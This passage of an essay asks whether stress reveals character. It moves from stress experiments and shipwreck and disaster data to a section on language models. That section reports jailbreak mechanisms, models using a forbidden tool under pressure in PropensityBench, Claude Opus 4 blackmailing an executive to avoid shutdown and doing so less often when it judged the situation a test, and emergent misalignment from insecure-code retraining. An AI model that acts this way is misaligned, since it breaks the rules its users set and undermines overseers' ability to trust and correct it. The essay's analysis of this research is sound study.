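*Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022) combined 23 studies with a total of 2,197 participants. On average, stressed people were 0.06 standard deviations less generous, trusting or cooperative in games than unstressed people, which is no real difference. The type of stressor, the participants' sex and the delay between the stress and the game did not change this result.

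Small samples help explain why the studies disagree. The average study in this meta-analysis had about 96 participants, and with 48 people in each group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.4 to be statistically significant. As in the depletion research, chance findings of that size are easier to publish than null results, but here they could point in either direction. If researchers published findings in both directions equally often, the average effect would stay near zero, but the published studies would appear to contradict each other.

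A later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Social and Nonsocial Decision Making* (2024), covers 27 studies that used the Trier test and is more favorable to stress. In the summary published with the data, Kluwe-Schiavon (2023) concludes that stress tends to increase cooperation. Fewer than 27 of the studies bear on this conclusion, because some tested only decisions that affected nobody else. Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) still called the effects of stress on decisions "somewhat unreliable".

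Nitschke and colleagues did find some differences depending on how complex the decision was and whether the money went to a person or a charity. The second difference may explain an early contradiction. Vinkers and colleagues had found that stressed men were less willing to donate to charity, while the men in Zurich became more generous. Margittai (2015) pointed out that the Zurich men were dealing with real people, though strangers.

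### Punishment and spite

Two findings on how people act when they can hurt each other give little support to the idea that stress brings out hostility. Nitschke and colleagues found that, on average, stress hardly changed people's willingness to give up money to punish someone (a difference of −0.11). According to *Sex differences in the effects of acute stress on behavior*, stressed women were less likely than unstressed women to refuse offers in the ultimatum game.

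In the experiment in China, participants also watched one player divide 100 coins unfairly with another, and could spend some of their own 50 coins to punish the unfair player. Each coin they spent cost that player three. Stressed participants didn't punish more often than the others, but they spent 7.98 coins on average compared with 4.96, so the unfair player lost about 24 coins instead of 15. By contrast, a more recent study, *Acute stress during witnessing injustice* (2024), reports a shift under stress away from punishing the offender and toward helping the victim.

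Punishment in these games is a poor measure of hostility. A player who pays to punish an unfair stranger may be angry or may care about fairness, and one who accepts 2 units out of 50 may be forgiving or may just want the 2 units. The students in Tokyo played the joy-of-destruction game, which avoids this ambiguity because a player who gives up some of his own earnings to reduce someone else's does it purely out of nastiness. Stress didn't reliably make the students nastier. But destroying a stranger's earnings is milder than giving him electric shocks, as men did in the alcohol experiments, and nobody had insulted these students first.

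### Allies and examiners

Averages may be close to zero because stressed people treat different people differently. Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues (2026), in *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, put 121 young adults through the group version of the Trier test. They then faced the same choices twice, first with other participants and then with the interviewers who had just judged them. The table shows how often, on average, they chose each option.

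| Choice | With a fellow participant | With an interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 63% | 51% |
| Repaid trust | 77% | 60% |
| Shared | 71% | 57% |
| Punished an unfair offer | 14% | 19% |

The differences were statistically reliable, though the one for punishment was less robust than the others. If Martin resembled these participants, he would leave the board meeting feeling somewhat warmer toward Ruth than toward the board. An observer who saw him only with the board might think he was a resentful person.

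However, everyone in this experiment was under stress, and Oswald and colleagues admit they can't rule out that people are always less generous to examiners than to their peers. If stress was responsible, participants who had a stronger stress response should have distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of partner, but they didn't. The interviewers also always came second, so some participants may have seen that the experiment invited a comparison and adjusted their choices. Participants also retaliated little, sharing with the people who had stared at them without a smile more often than they kept everything.

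### Wanting company

The theory behind the friendlier results is *tend and befriend*, which the psychologist Shelley Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2000. According to the theory, which originally focused on women, stressed people protect their children and seek out others because a group is safer than an individual. Buchanan and Preston (2014) use it in *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* to argue against the common assumption that stress mainly makes people aggressive.

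If the theory is right, stress gives people a new reason to be kind, as the altering reading claims, rather than uncovering a kindness they were hiding. One measurement from the experiment with 94 women supports this directly. Participants repeatedly rated how much they wished to have someone close to them there, and this wish grew more in the stressed women than in the others. Since it grew during a speech and an arithmetic test, the situation partly produced it.

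It is less clear that wanting company explains the sharing. The players were anonymous, so giving 15 units to a stranger couldn't bring anyone company or protection. Perhaps people who want company become friendlier in general, even when it doesn't benefit them. Company also doesn't reliably provide the calm that would make it worth seeking. Frisch and colleagues describe an experiment in which support from a romantic partner before the Trier test lowered men's cortisol response, while women's tended to rise. This is an odd result for a theory first proposed for women, but every supporter was of the opposite sex to the participant, so the supporter's sex may have mattered instead.

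### Falling back on habit

Another theory holds that stress changes how people choose rather than what they want. Schwabe and Wolf, in *Stress prompts habit behavior in humans* (2009), taught people which actions would get them chocolate milk and which would get them orange juice, then let them have their fill of one of the two. Afterwards, unstressed people chose the action for that flavor less often because they no longer wanted it, but stressed people kept choosing it. They had switched from planning their actions around what they currently wanted to repeating past actions out of habit.

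This is a version of the degrading reading, but it predicts the reverse of what most people would expect from Martin. If he has been polite to Ruth every day for years, politeness is his habit, so stress should make him more likely to stay polite, even when he has good reason to complain. Only someone who is habitually rude should become ruder. On this account, stress reveals the behavior a person has practiced most, which his colleagues have already seen.

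Ying and colleagues suggest that stressed people are generous because cooperation is the intuitive response. But the 21 laboratories that tested whether hurried people are more cooperative found practically no difference, so this explanation has weak support. Forbes and colleagues also connect their result to habit. The stressed men favored themselves whether the work was easy or hard, which could mean that they had stopped adjusting to the circumstances. Since a return to habit can explain both more and less generosity, researchers need to measure people's habits beforehand to test this explanation.

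It is also unclear how much the Trier test weakens self-control. The students in Tokyo did no worse under stress on problems with tempting wrong answers. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found that stress did not consistently make people prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one later. If people can still resist these temptations, stress hasn't removed the self-control that is supposed to hide their true motives. It is fair to object that these experiments are too mild to test whether stress reveals true motives. But then a sharp word after a bad meeting is also poor evidence of hidden resentment, because a bad meeting isn't obviously more stressful than the Trier test.

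### Do stressed people become more like themselves?

Stress might make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, much as alcohol makes some drinkers far more aggressive than others. These opposite changes could cancel out across a group, so the near-zero average effect in the meta-analysis doesn't rule this out.

Several researchers have looked for this pattern by measuring how much people already care about others. They often use a *social value orientation* test, in which people choose between ways of dividing money or points with someone else.

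| Measured before or apart from stress | What happened under stress | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish orientation (Ying and colleagues) | Giving rose about equally in selfish and unselfish people | Unchanged |
| Selfish orientation (Forbes and colleagues) | Selfish men who reported more stress worked less for Thomas, relative to themselves | Grew |
| Skill at imagining other people's thoughts (Scimex) | Skilled people gave less as their cortisol rose, and others didn't change | Shrank |

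The title of Ying and colleagues' paper is misleading on this point. A person's orientation made no significant difference to the effect of stress on giving (p = 0.80). It mattered only for the relation between a change in heart rhythm and how much people paid to punish, which was one significant result among several tests.

The evidence from Forbes and colleagues is stronger but still indirect. When they compared the stressed group with the control group, the effect of stress did not depend on how selfish the men were (p = 0.37). It depended on selfishness only when they measured stress by how stressed the men in both groups said they felt (p = 0.02). The experiment did not assign those feelings, so the men who felt more stressed may have differed in other ways. Forbes and colleagues found no such pattern when they used cortisol. Scimex's *Altruistic people become more selfish when put under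 stress* reports the result in the last row, which is the opposite of amplification because the people who had given most before the stressful task were the ones who cut back. But Forbes and colleagues also cite an experiment in which rising cortisol went with more generosity in highly empathetic people and less in others.

If stress increased the difference between generous and selfish people, the amounts people give should vary more under stress, which researchers can check without a personality test. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, giving varied slightly less under stress, with a standard deviation of 16.84 tokens in the stressed group and 18.62 in the control group. One small experiment isn't conclusive, but other researchers could make the same comparison with data they already have.

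The altering reading currently has somewhat better support than amplification, mainly because the women increasingly wanted company and sharing increased in two experiments with properly matched control groups. This support is tentative because of the larger null result from Tokyo and the meta-analysis.

### Helping someone avoid a shock

The threat in the Trier test is embarrassment. In *Help or flight?* (2020), Vieira and colleagues used electric shocks instead. Participants repeatedly decided whether to help another person avoid a shock, at the risk of getting one themselves. Whether their own risk was high or low, they helped more often when the shock was about to arrive than when it was further off. Their hearts also beat faster when it was about to arrive, so they were more prepared to act when they helped most.

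Participants did not help less as the shock approached, although they should have if self-preservation were the motive that danger uncovers. Those who described themselves as more concerned about others also helped more when the threat was close, but no such relation appeared when it was distant. This is some of the better evidence that a threat can bring out existing differences between people.

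However, the approaching shock also threatened the other person. As it got closer, the participant had more to fear, but the other person also needed help more urgently, which would give even a calm person a reason to help. To test whether fear itself makes people helpful, an experimenter would have to threaten the helper while keeping the other person's need the same.

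## What people do in real danger

The electric shocks in the last experiment were unpleasant but harmless, and researchers may not make volunteers fear for their lives. To learn what people do when they could die, researchers have to rely on passenger lists, official inquiries, survivors' accounts and security footage.

These records lack much of what an experiment provides. Nobody assigned passengers at random to a fast or a slow sinking, so any two disasters differ in many ways besides speed. Nobody measured the passengers' kindness or self-control beforehand, either. Survivors' accounts also leave out some of the best behavior and some of the worst, because a man who gave up his place in a lifeboat probably drowned, and one who pushed his way in had good reason to keep quiet about it.

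### The Titanic and the Lusitania

The *Titanic* took 160 minutes to sink after hitting an iceberg in 1912. Three years later a German submarine torpedoed the *Lusitania*, which sank in less than 20. *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2010) compared who survived. Women were far more likely than men to survive the *Titanic*, as the norm of "women and children first" requires, but slightly less likely to survive the *Lusitania*.

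The researchers concluded that time pressure was crucial. Torgler told Science News that people on the *Lusitania* had only a couple of minutes, so "very instinctive behavior" emerged. This resembles the view that stress reveals true motives, because it treats self-preservation as the underlying motive and manners as needing time to take effect.

The table adds three ships to these two. The figures come from the appendix to Elinder and Erixson's 2012 working paper, *Every man for himself*.

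| Ship | Time to sink | Captain ordered women and children first | Women who survived | Men who survived | Crew who survived | Passengers who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | 160 minutes | Yes | 73% | 21% | 24% | 38% |
| Lusitania, 1915 | Under 20 minutes | Yes | 37% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Empress of Ireland, 1914 | 14 minutes | No record of it | 11% | 40% | 59% | 21% |
| Admiral Nakhimov, 1986 | About 7 minutes | No | 64% | 69% | 82% | 60% |
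| Estonia, 1994 | Nearly an hour | No record of it | 5% | 22% | 20% | 12% |

The *Titanic*'s crew survived less often than its passengers, but this is weak evidence that they sacrificed themselves. Most of the crew were men, and the crew survived somewhat more often than the adult male passengers, only 17 percent of whom survived.

*Behavior under Extreme Conditions* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2011) calls the *Titanic* a quasi-natural field experiment, but comparing it with the *Lusitania* involves only two ships, so any other difference between them could explain the result. The *Lusitania* tilted heavily and kept moving, which made its lifeboats hard to launch. Both captains ordered that women and children be saved first. Officers on the *Titanic* reportedly shot at men who disobeyed, while Elinder and Erixson found no sign that anyone enforced the order on the *Lusitania*. The men on the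 *Titanic* may have followed the order because they had more time to act decently or because they feared the officers.

### Eighteen shipwrecks

Data from more ships can help separate these explanations. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers over 15,000 people in 18 disasters from 1852 to 2011. Women had a clear survival advantage over men on only two ships, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, a British ship that ran aground off South Africa in 1852. They had a clear disadvantage on 11 ships, and the other five showed no clear difference. Crew members survived at a higher rate than passengers on nine ships and at about the same rate on the rest.

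On the ships other than the two famous ones, women's survival rate was 16.7 percentage points below men's. Adjusting for the fact that most of the crew were men reduces the gap to 12.6 points. Elinder and Erixson use estimates from a statistical model when they describe women's survival rate as about half of men's (17.9 against 34.6 percent). In the raw passenger totals, 27 percent of women and 37 percent of men survived, as did 15 percent of children on the ships that kept records of children.

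The evidence did not support the explanation based on time. Women did no worse, relative to men, when a ship sank quickly. Men and women survived at similar rates on the *Admiral Nakhimov*, which sank in minutes, but men were four times as likely as women to survive on the *Estonia*, which took nearly an hour to sink. So the *Titanic* was an exception, and men don't usually put women first when a ship sinks slowly.

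Elinder and Erixson think the captain's orders matter more. Both ships on which women had an advantage were among the five whose captains ordered priority for them. If two ships were picked at random from the 18, the chance that both would be among those five is about 6.5 percent. But the order often failed. On the *Arctic* and the *Northfleet*, whose captains also gave it, women's survival rates were 20 and 23 percentage points below men's. In the researchers' fullest model, the order improved women's survival rate relative to men's by 9.6 points, but in a simpler test the improvement was only 1.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

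The classification of the ships is also uncertain. The working paper reports that the captain of the Danish ship *Norge* gave the order, apparently without enforcing it, yet the data list the ship as having had no order. The *Lusitania*'s captain did much the same, but the data list his ship as having had one. Because there are so few orders to study, a single doubtful case could affect the results.

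Two other results fit poorly with the idea that fear releases one fixed instinct. Women's survival disadvantage was about 10 percentage points larger on British ships than on others, despite British men's reputation for gallantry, and about 7 points smaller after the First World War. Different norms might explain this variation, but so might lighter clothes and better swimming.

### Survival rates and selfishness

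Elinder and Erixson's figures support the claim that men in these disasters rarely gave women enough priority to offset the men's advantages. That is narrower than their own summary of human behavior in the disasters, "every man for himself". Men are stronger on average, which helps in climbing a tilting staircase full of debris. Survival rates also don't distinguish a man who survives by climbing out alone in the dark from one who survives by pulling a woman off the ladder.

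Suppose 100 men and 100 women are on a sinking ship, and 35 of the men and 15 of the women could get out by themselves. If ten of those 35 men each bring out a woman who would otherwise have drowned, 35 men and 25 women survive. Men still survive at a clearly higher rate, although more than a quarter of the surviving men saved someone's life.

The crew's higher survival rate has innocent explanations too. On the *Empress of Ireland*, 59 percent of the crew survived but only 21 percent of the passengers. According to Elinder and Erixson's working paper, the official inquiry found no selfishness or cowardice among the crew. The captain had called all hands on deck when he saw that a collision was inevitable, so the crew were already there while the passengers were asleep. On the *Atlantic*, which ran aground off Canada in 1873, none of the 235 women survived. The inquiry still praised the captain,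 who had stayed on the wreck until all the survivors were ashore.

The choice of ships may also make people look less cooperative than they are. Elinder and Erixson included a disaster only if at least 5 percent of those aboard died. That rule leaves out any evacuation so orderly that nearly everyone lived, and cooperation might have worked best in those evacuations.

### Why sociologists think panic is rare

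Popular accounts of disasters predict panic. *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster* traces systematic American research on disasters to around 1950, when the US military paid university teams to find out how civilians would respond to stressful conditions. Military officials assumed that people would panic and become aggressive. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began his career in this early research, concluded that panic is rare and defended that view for decades. Frightened people may sensibly run out of a burning building, but he counted this as panic only if they lost control of themselves and disregarded everyone around them.

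Later work mostly supports him. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a study of an evacuation drill, treats widespread panic and selfishness as a myth that media reports reinforce and emergency planners build into policy. Even Torgler, who thinks instinct prevailed on the *Lusitania*, said in Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* that the two sinkings don't fit the traditional story of mass panic. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* describes research on Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that combined observation, interviews and documents. It found that helping was by far the most common response, although the news had reported massive antisocial behavior.

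Panic does sometimes happen. Witnesses from the *Estonia* described people panicking in narrow corridors that debris had made almost impassable. Some people on the same ship helped others out of the water and into life rafts, at obvious risk to themselves.

After the bombings of three London Underground trains and a bus in July 2005, the psychologists Drury, Cocking and Reicher collected accounts from survivors. The survivors described a great deal of mutual help and very little selfishness, and many remembered feeling united with the strangers around them. The psychologists' explanation is that commuters who had been ignoring each other began to think of themselves as one group because they faced the same threat. If they are right, the bombs gave people a new reason to care about each other, which fits the altering reading. But survivors who helped each other may have remembered more unity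 than they felt at the time.

According to *Theorizing disaster communitas*, the writer Rebecca Solnit takes this kind of evidence to show that disasters reveal who we are, and that we are generous. Like Lucretius, she infers people's true character from how they act in danger. By the same reasoning, someone who had studied only the sinking of the *Estonia* could conclude that people are selfish.

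The disasters also differ in how dangerous it is to help. Sharing water or bandaging a stranger's leg rarely means dying in their place, but giving up a lifeboat seat may. The *Norge* carried 795 people and had lifeboat space for 251. The same person could, without having changed, help strangers in a bombed train and refuse to give up a seat in a lifeboat.

Spending longer together doesn't seem to be enough to create solidarity. Elinder and Erixson expected men to treat women better after several days at sea, when people had got to know one another, but found no such effect. They also found that people travelling in groups were less likely to survive. Perhaps families and friends lost time looking for each other, though nobody can confirm this from the records.

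### Street fights on camera

Surveillance footage records what people do, so researchers don't have to rely on memory. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated disagreements to serious violence. They defined intervening as making calming gestures, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, or comforting or helping a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the three cities.

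This figure is for conflicts, and the figure for individuals is much lower. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. If each of 16 people had only a 14 percent chance of intervening and decided independently, at least one would intervene about 91 percent of the time. A victim can therefore expect help even though most bystanders do nothing. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1, which at odds of 10 to 1 would raise the chance from 90.9 to 91.7 percent.

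Philpot and colleagues cite lower estimates from earlier research. In an analysis of official case files, bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8 percent of incidents, and in observations in bars they calmed things down in roughly 26 to 40 percent. Case files and observers' notes leave out a lot of what happens in a chaotic fight, so the camera footage is probably more accurate. However, Philpot's team counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including any friends who were with them, so some of those who intervened may have been helping a friend rather than protecting a stranger.

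The footage is also weak evidence about mortal danger, mainly because bystanders who intervened faced a low risk of being victimized, as a later study by Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2021) found in *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*. Some of the conflicts were also mild. Many of the cameras covered streets full of bars, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking. If drink and a nearby fight simply released aggression, more people should have joined in than calmed things down. The study can't test this, because the researchers did not code aggressive interventions.

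### Rescuers who say they didn't think

In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected interviews with recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, an award for civilians who have risked their lives for strangers. Other people then read the rescuers' statements and rated most of their decisions as fast and intuitive, even when the rescuer would have had time to think.

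The interviews with medal winners can't show how often a first impulse is generous, because they leave out people who ran away or acted too late. Someone who thinks for 30 seconds before jumping into the river, for example, may find that the swimmer has already drowned. The large replication of the hurried-choice experiments, which did include everyone, found hurried people no more generous than others.

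The testimony has other weaknesses. People who have been called heroes may tell a reporter "I just acted" out of modesty, and people often don't know how they reached a decision. An impulse can also come from practice. A nurse who starts treating an injured stranger without thinking may be repeating what she does every day, which would fit the theory that stress makes people fall back on habit.

### What danger can show about one person

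People in the same disaster behave differently. Survivors of the *Admiral Nakhimov* shipwreck remembered some passengers trying to save others and some saving themselves at other people's expense. These differences could reflect character, but they could also depend on who could swim, who was near a raft and who had a child to find. Unlike the shock experiment, shipwreck records include no separate measure of people's concern for others, so they can't show whether danger brings out existing differences in that concern.

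Going back to rescue someone is better evidence about a person than running away. Fear pushes almost everyone toward the exit, so a person who goes the other way must have a strong reason. Suppose the office is on fire and Ruth is trapped. Of her 100 colleagues, 20 care about her deeply, and half of those would go back for her. Of the other 80, only 2 would. If Martin goes back, the chance that he cares deeply rises from 20 to 83 percent. If he runs, it falls only to 11 percent, because nearly everybody runs, including half of those who care deeply. If Martin is the floor's fire warden, his going back is weaker evidence that he cares, because checking the rooms is his duty.

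## Language models under jailbreaks, pressure and narrow retraining

It should be easier to learn what pressure reveals about a language model than about a person. Researchers may not set an office on fire to see whether Martin would go back for Ruth, and a real fire would test him only once. But they can put a model through the same emergency thousands of times, starting each run from an identical copy with no memory of the others, and they can change one sentence of the scenario while keeping the rest.

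A threat produced under a jailbreak doesn't by itself show a model's real disposition, though some users conclude that it does, even when the model has been polite for months. As with Martin, the bad tendency would have to be both older than the lapse and more truly the model's own than the restraint. Pretraining does come before post-training, but being older didn't make Martin's envy more his own, and pretraining doesn't give a model a single raw character for post-training to cover up.

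### A mask, a simulator or a selected character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares several views of what lies behind the assistant. On the mask view, the language model is something like an alien creature, which cartoons draw as a tentacled monster called a shoggoth, and the friendly assistant is a mask it wears for its own purposes. In extreme situations, the creature could take the mask off and pursue goals nobody gave it. If this is right, very different jailbreaks should expose the same goals.

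On the simulator view, a language model plays whatever character the text calls for, with no self behind the characters, and a jailbreak calls for a different character. Marks and two colleagues credit earlier versions of this idea to several writers, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. Their own version, the persona selection model, adds that a model learns to imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters during pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. They published this account on the blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and say they are unsure how complete it is.

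If a model had goals of its own, they might appear in text that isn't part of a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. The model continued the text as if the request were a line in a computer file, rather than writing a poem or a plan. This counts against the strongest mask view, although a model skilled enough to hide its goals in conversation might also hide them here.

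Another of their experiments counts against the view that the model is a pure simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help with mass poisoning. It wrote the result that led to the harmless problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The pretrained model from which Anthropic built it typically gave the two results about equal chances over many variants of this test. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's lines as well as the Assistant's. But the preference that appeared in the user's lines was the Assistant's aversion to harmful work, which is the opposite of what a hidden villain would want.

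A model can give a deceptive answer without playing a deceptive character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's knowledge ends in 2020, so he is telling the truth when he gives users the same denial.

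### What a jailbreak can show

Suppose Ruth asks Martin, after his sixth drink, to say the cruellest thing he can think of about her, and keeps asking until he does. His answer would show that he can think of something cruel and that he gives in to persistence, but not that he wanted to hurt her. The same is true of a jailbreak, in which somebody wants forbidden text from a model and works to get it.

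| Claim about the model | Evidence needed | Can a jailbreak provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: it can produce the harmful text | One accurate example whose content the user didn't supply | Yes |
| Compliance: it produces the text when someone leads it there | Success rates over many requests, compared with the same requests made plainly | Yes, for that way of leading it |
| Pursuit: it works toward the harm unprompted | Harmful steps that nobody requested, in varied situations where a harmless alternative was available | No |

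A model's ability to carry out harmful requests and its compliance with them matter a great deal for safety, because working instructions help a criminal whatever the model's underlying disposition. But to say that a model is really disposed to cause harm is to say that it would pursue harm without being asked, and a prompt that asks for harm cannot establish that.

Jailbreaks also work in different ways, and some fit one reading better than another. Some give the model a character to play. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strong both when the model processes speech by morally questionable characters and during jailbreaks that assign a role. This suggests that these jailbreaks evoke a familiar type of character. They are closest to the altering reading, because the new character's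 aims come with the role.

Other jailbreaks look like gibberish. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit a flaw in the system and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, much as one might change a character's behavior by "intoxicating the story's author". They doubt that a meaningless string gives the model any reason to treat the Assistant as a willing criminal. Their account is a version of the view that such conditions weaken control rather than reveal motives. In other cases the Assistant breaks down completely and the model produces text that resembles its training data. A user who receives a threat cannot tell from its wording which of these happened.

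### A forbidden tool and a broken one

To test whether a model pursues harm, researchers have to let it choose harm without asking it to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models jobs in simulated workplaces where mistakes could be dangerous, such as biology laboratories and computer networks. The models acted through tools, which are commands a model can issue. One tool would do the job safely. Another would do it dangerously, and the instructions described the harm it would cause and forbade its use. The researchers made the safe tool fail every time and told the model that the underlying system was at fault, not the way it had used the tool.

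At first the model had only the job and the two tools. If it didn't use the forbidden one, it received up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people, with increasing pressure. Each test used one of six kinds of pressure: a deadline, financial losses, shrinking resources, a threat to replace the model, an offer of more power or a lack of oversight. With 979 scenarios, that made 5,874 tests. The table shows how often some of the models used the forbidden tool.

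| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

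Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash resemble Tom and Martin. They behaved almost identically without pressure, but by the end of the tests Claude had used the forbidden tool in 12 percent of them and Gemini in 78 percent. A calm test would have missed this difference, so the revealing reading is right that pressure can expose something. But Gemini may have given more weight to finishing the job, or less weight to the rule, as Clara's restraint was weaker than Tom's.

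The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent also overstates the effect of pressure. Models under pressure had up to 13 rounds to use the forbidden tool, while the no-pressure figure covers only the first round. If GPT-4o had a 4.7 percent chance of using the tool in every round, whatever the messages said, it would have used it in about 47 percent of tests by the end, which almost exactly matches its actual rate. The same calculation predicts only 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its actual rate, so repetition alone can't easily explain its behavior. The calculation is crude, since a model that refuses once will probably refuse the same thing again. A better comparison would be with copies of the model that received the same number of neutral reminders.

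The last column of the table tests the effect of cues, like the slot machine that displayed the odds in large or small letters. Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the explicit warnings. OpenAI o4-mini then used it almost four times as often. Because the rate changed this much with the name, the rate under either name is a poor measure of a fixed willingness to do harm. The result fits the degrading reading better, because the model's behavior depended more on a prominent word than on the described consequences.

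The models understood the rule. When the researchers asked them whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they said no in over 99 percent of cases. Their most common justification for using it anyway was that the job required it. Sehwag and colleagues assume throughout that the models are trying to finish their work and have no malicious intent. Because the safe tool was broken, a model could only break the rule, keep trying or give up, and GPT-4o gave up in about half of the rounds. The experiment therefore measures how much a model will sacrifice to complete a task. It would show that a model pursues harm only if the model chose the forbidden tool when the safe one worked.

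### Blackmail in a simulated office

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, also tested models without asking them to cause harm. It gave models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the messages that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs.

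In another version, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. On the mask view, this is alarming because the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, so safety tests would make models look better than they are.

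But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs. The model judged whether the situation was real and decided to blackmail in the same reasoning, so something earlier in that reasoning may have led to both. The model might also write that it is being tested without believing it. To find out whether the belief affects blackmail, experimenters would have to vary the signs that the situation is real while keeping the temptation the same.

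Another explanation, the simulator view, is that the model continues the story its input suggests. An inbox that contains little besides a shutdown and an affair reads like the opening of a thriller, and blackmail is the obvious next scene. When the model writes that the situation is a test, it is continuing a different story, about an AI system being tested. On this view, neither 55.1 nor 6.5 percent is the model's true rate of blackmail, just as neither the Martin who insults Ruth nor the Martin who toasts her is his true self.

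Results on later models are scarce. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, includes a small replication of two of the scenarios. In it, every model clearly refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit before the model had decided, though they seemed to be heading toward a refusal. Newer models may be safer, or they may have learned to handle these two widely publicized scenarios. The study calls for harder and less public ones. None of the 12 models in PropensityBench dates from 2026, so its rates may not apply to current systems.

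### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Researchers can also change the model instead of its situation. In 2025 Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The retrained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. This spread of misconduct from narrow training is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6 percent on a broader set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

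When Betley's team presented the flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misconduct largely disappeared, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause it. According to the persona selection model, the effect depends on what kind of character would write such code. Someone who secretly puts flaws into another person's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is just following instructions. Training on the secret flaws therefore makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

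Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that it also occurred after retraining on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o retrained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

They also directly tested the idea that safety training hides a bad character, using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. If refusals were holding back a bad character, this version should have shown it. It scored 7 percent for misalignment because it gave harmful replies in a few narrow areas, but it showed no general malice. Retraining on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, about as much as the same retraining did to the version with safety training. The version without refusals had still been trained to be helpful, so it wasn't a purely pretrained model. Even so, the result is hard to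 reconcile with the idea that only safety training was restraining a bad character.

### Revealed, created or damaged

Other evidence suggests that retraining draws on something already in the model. Before any harmful retraining, Nadaf identified a pattern of internal activity in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking this pattern during retraining cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But blocking it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the method may have stopped the model from learning the habit in the first place rather than stopping the habit from spreading.

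In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to likely sources among a million web documents. The best matches included recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that measurements taken before the harmful retraining could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

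These studies show that the model already had the abilities it needed to act like a villain, but not that it was already disposed to use them that way. Nadaf's original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at ordinary questions. A novelist who has read thousands of crime stories can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill. If something later made him murderous, his reading might explain his methods, but the wish to kill would be new. Similarly, the retraining seems to have created a disposition from abilities the model already had.

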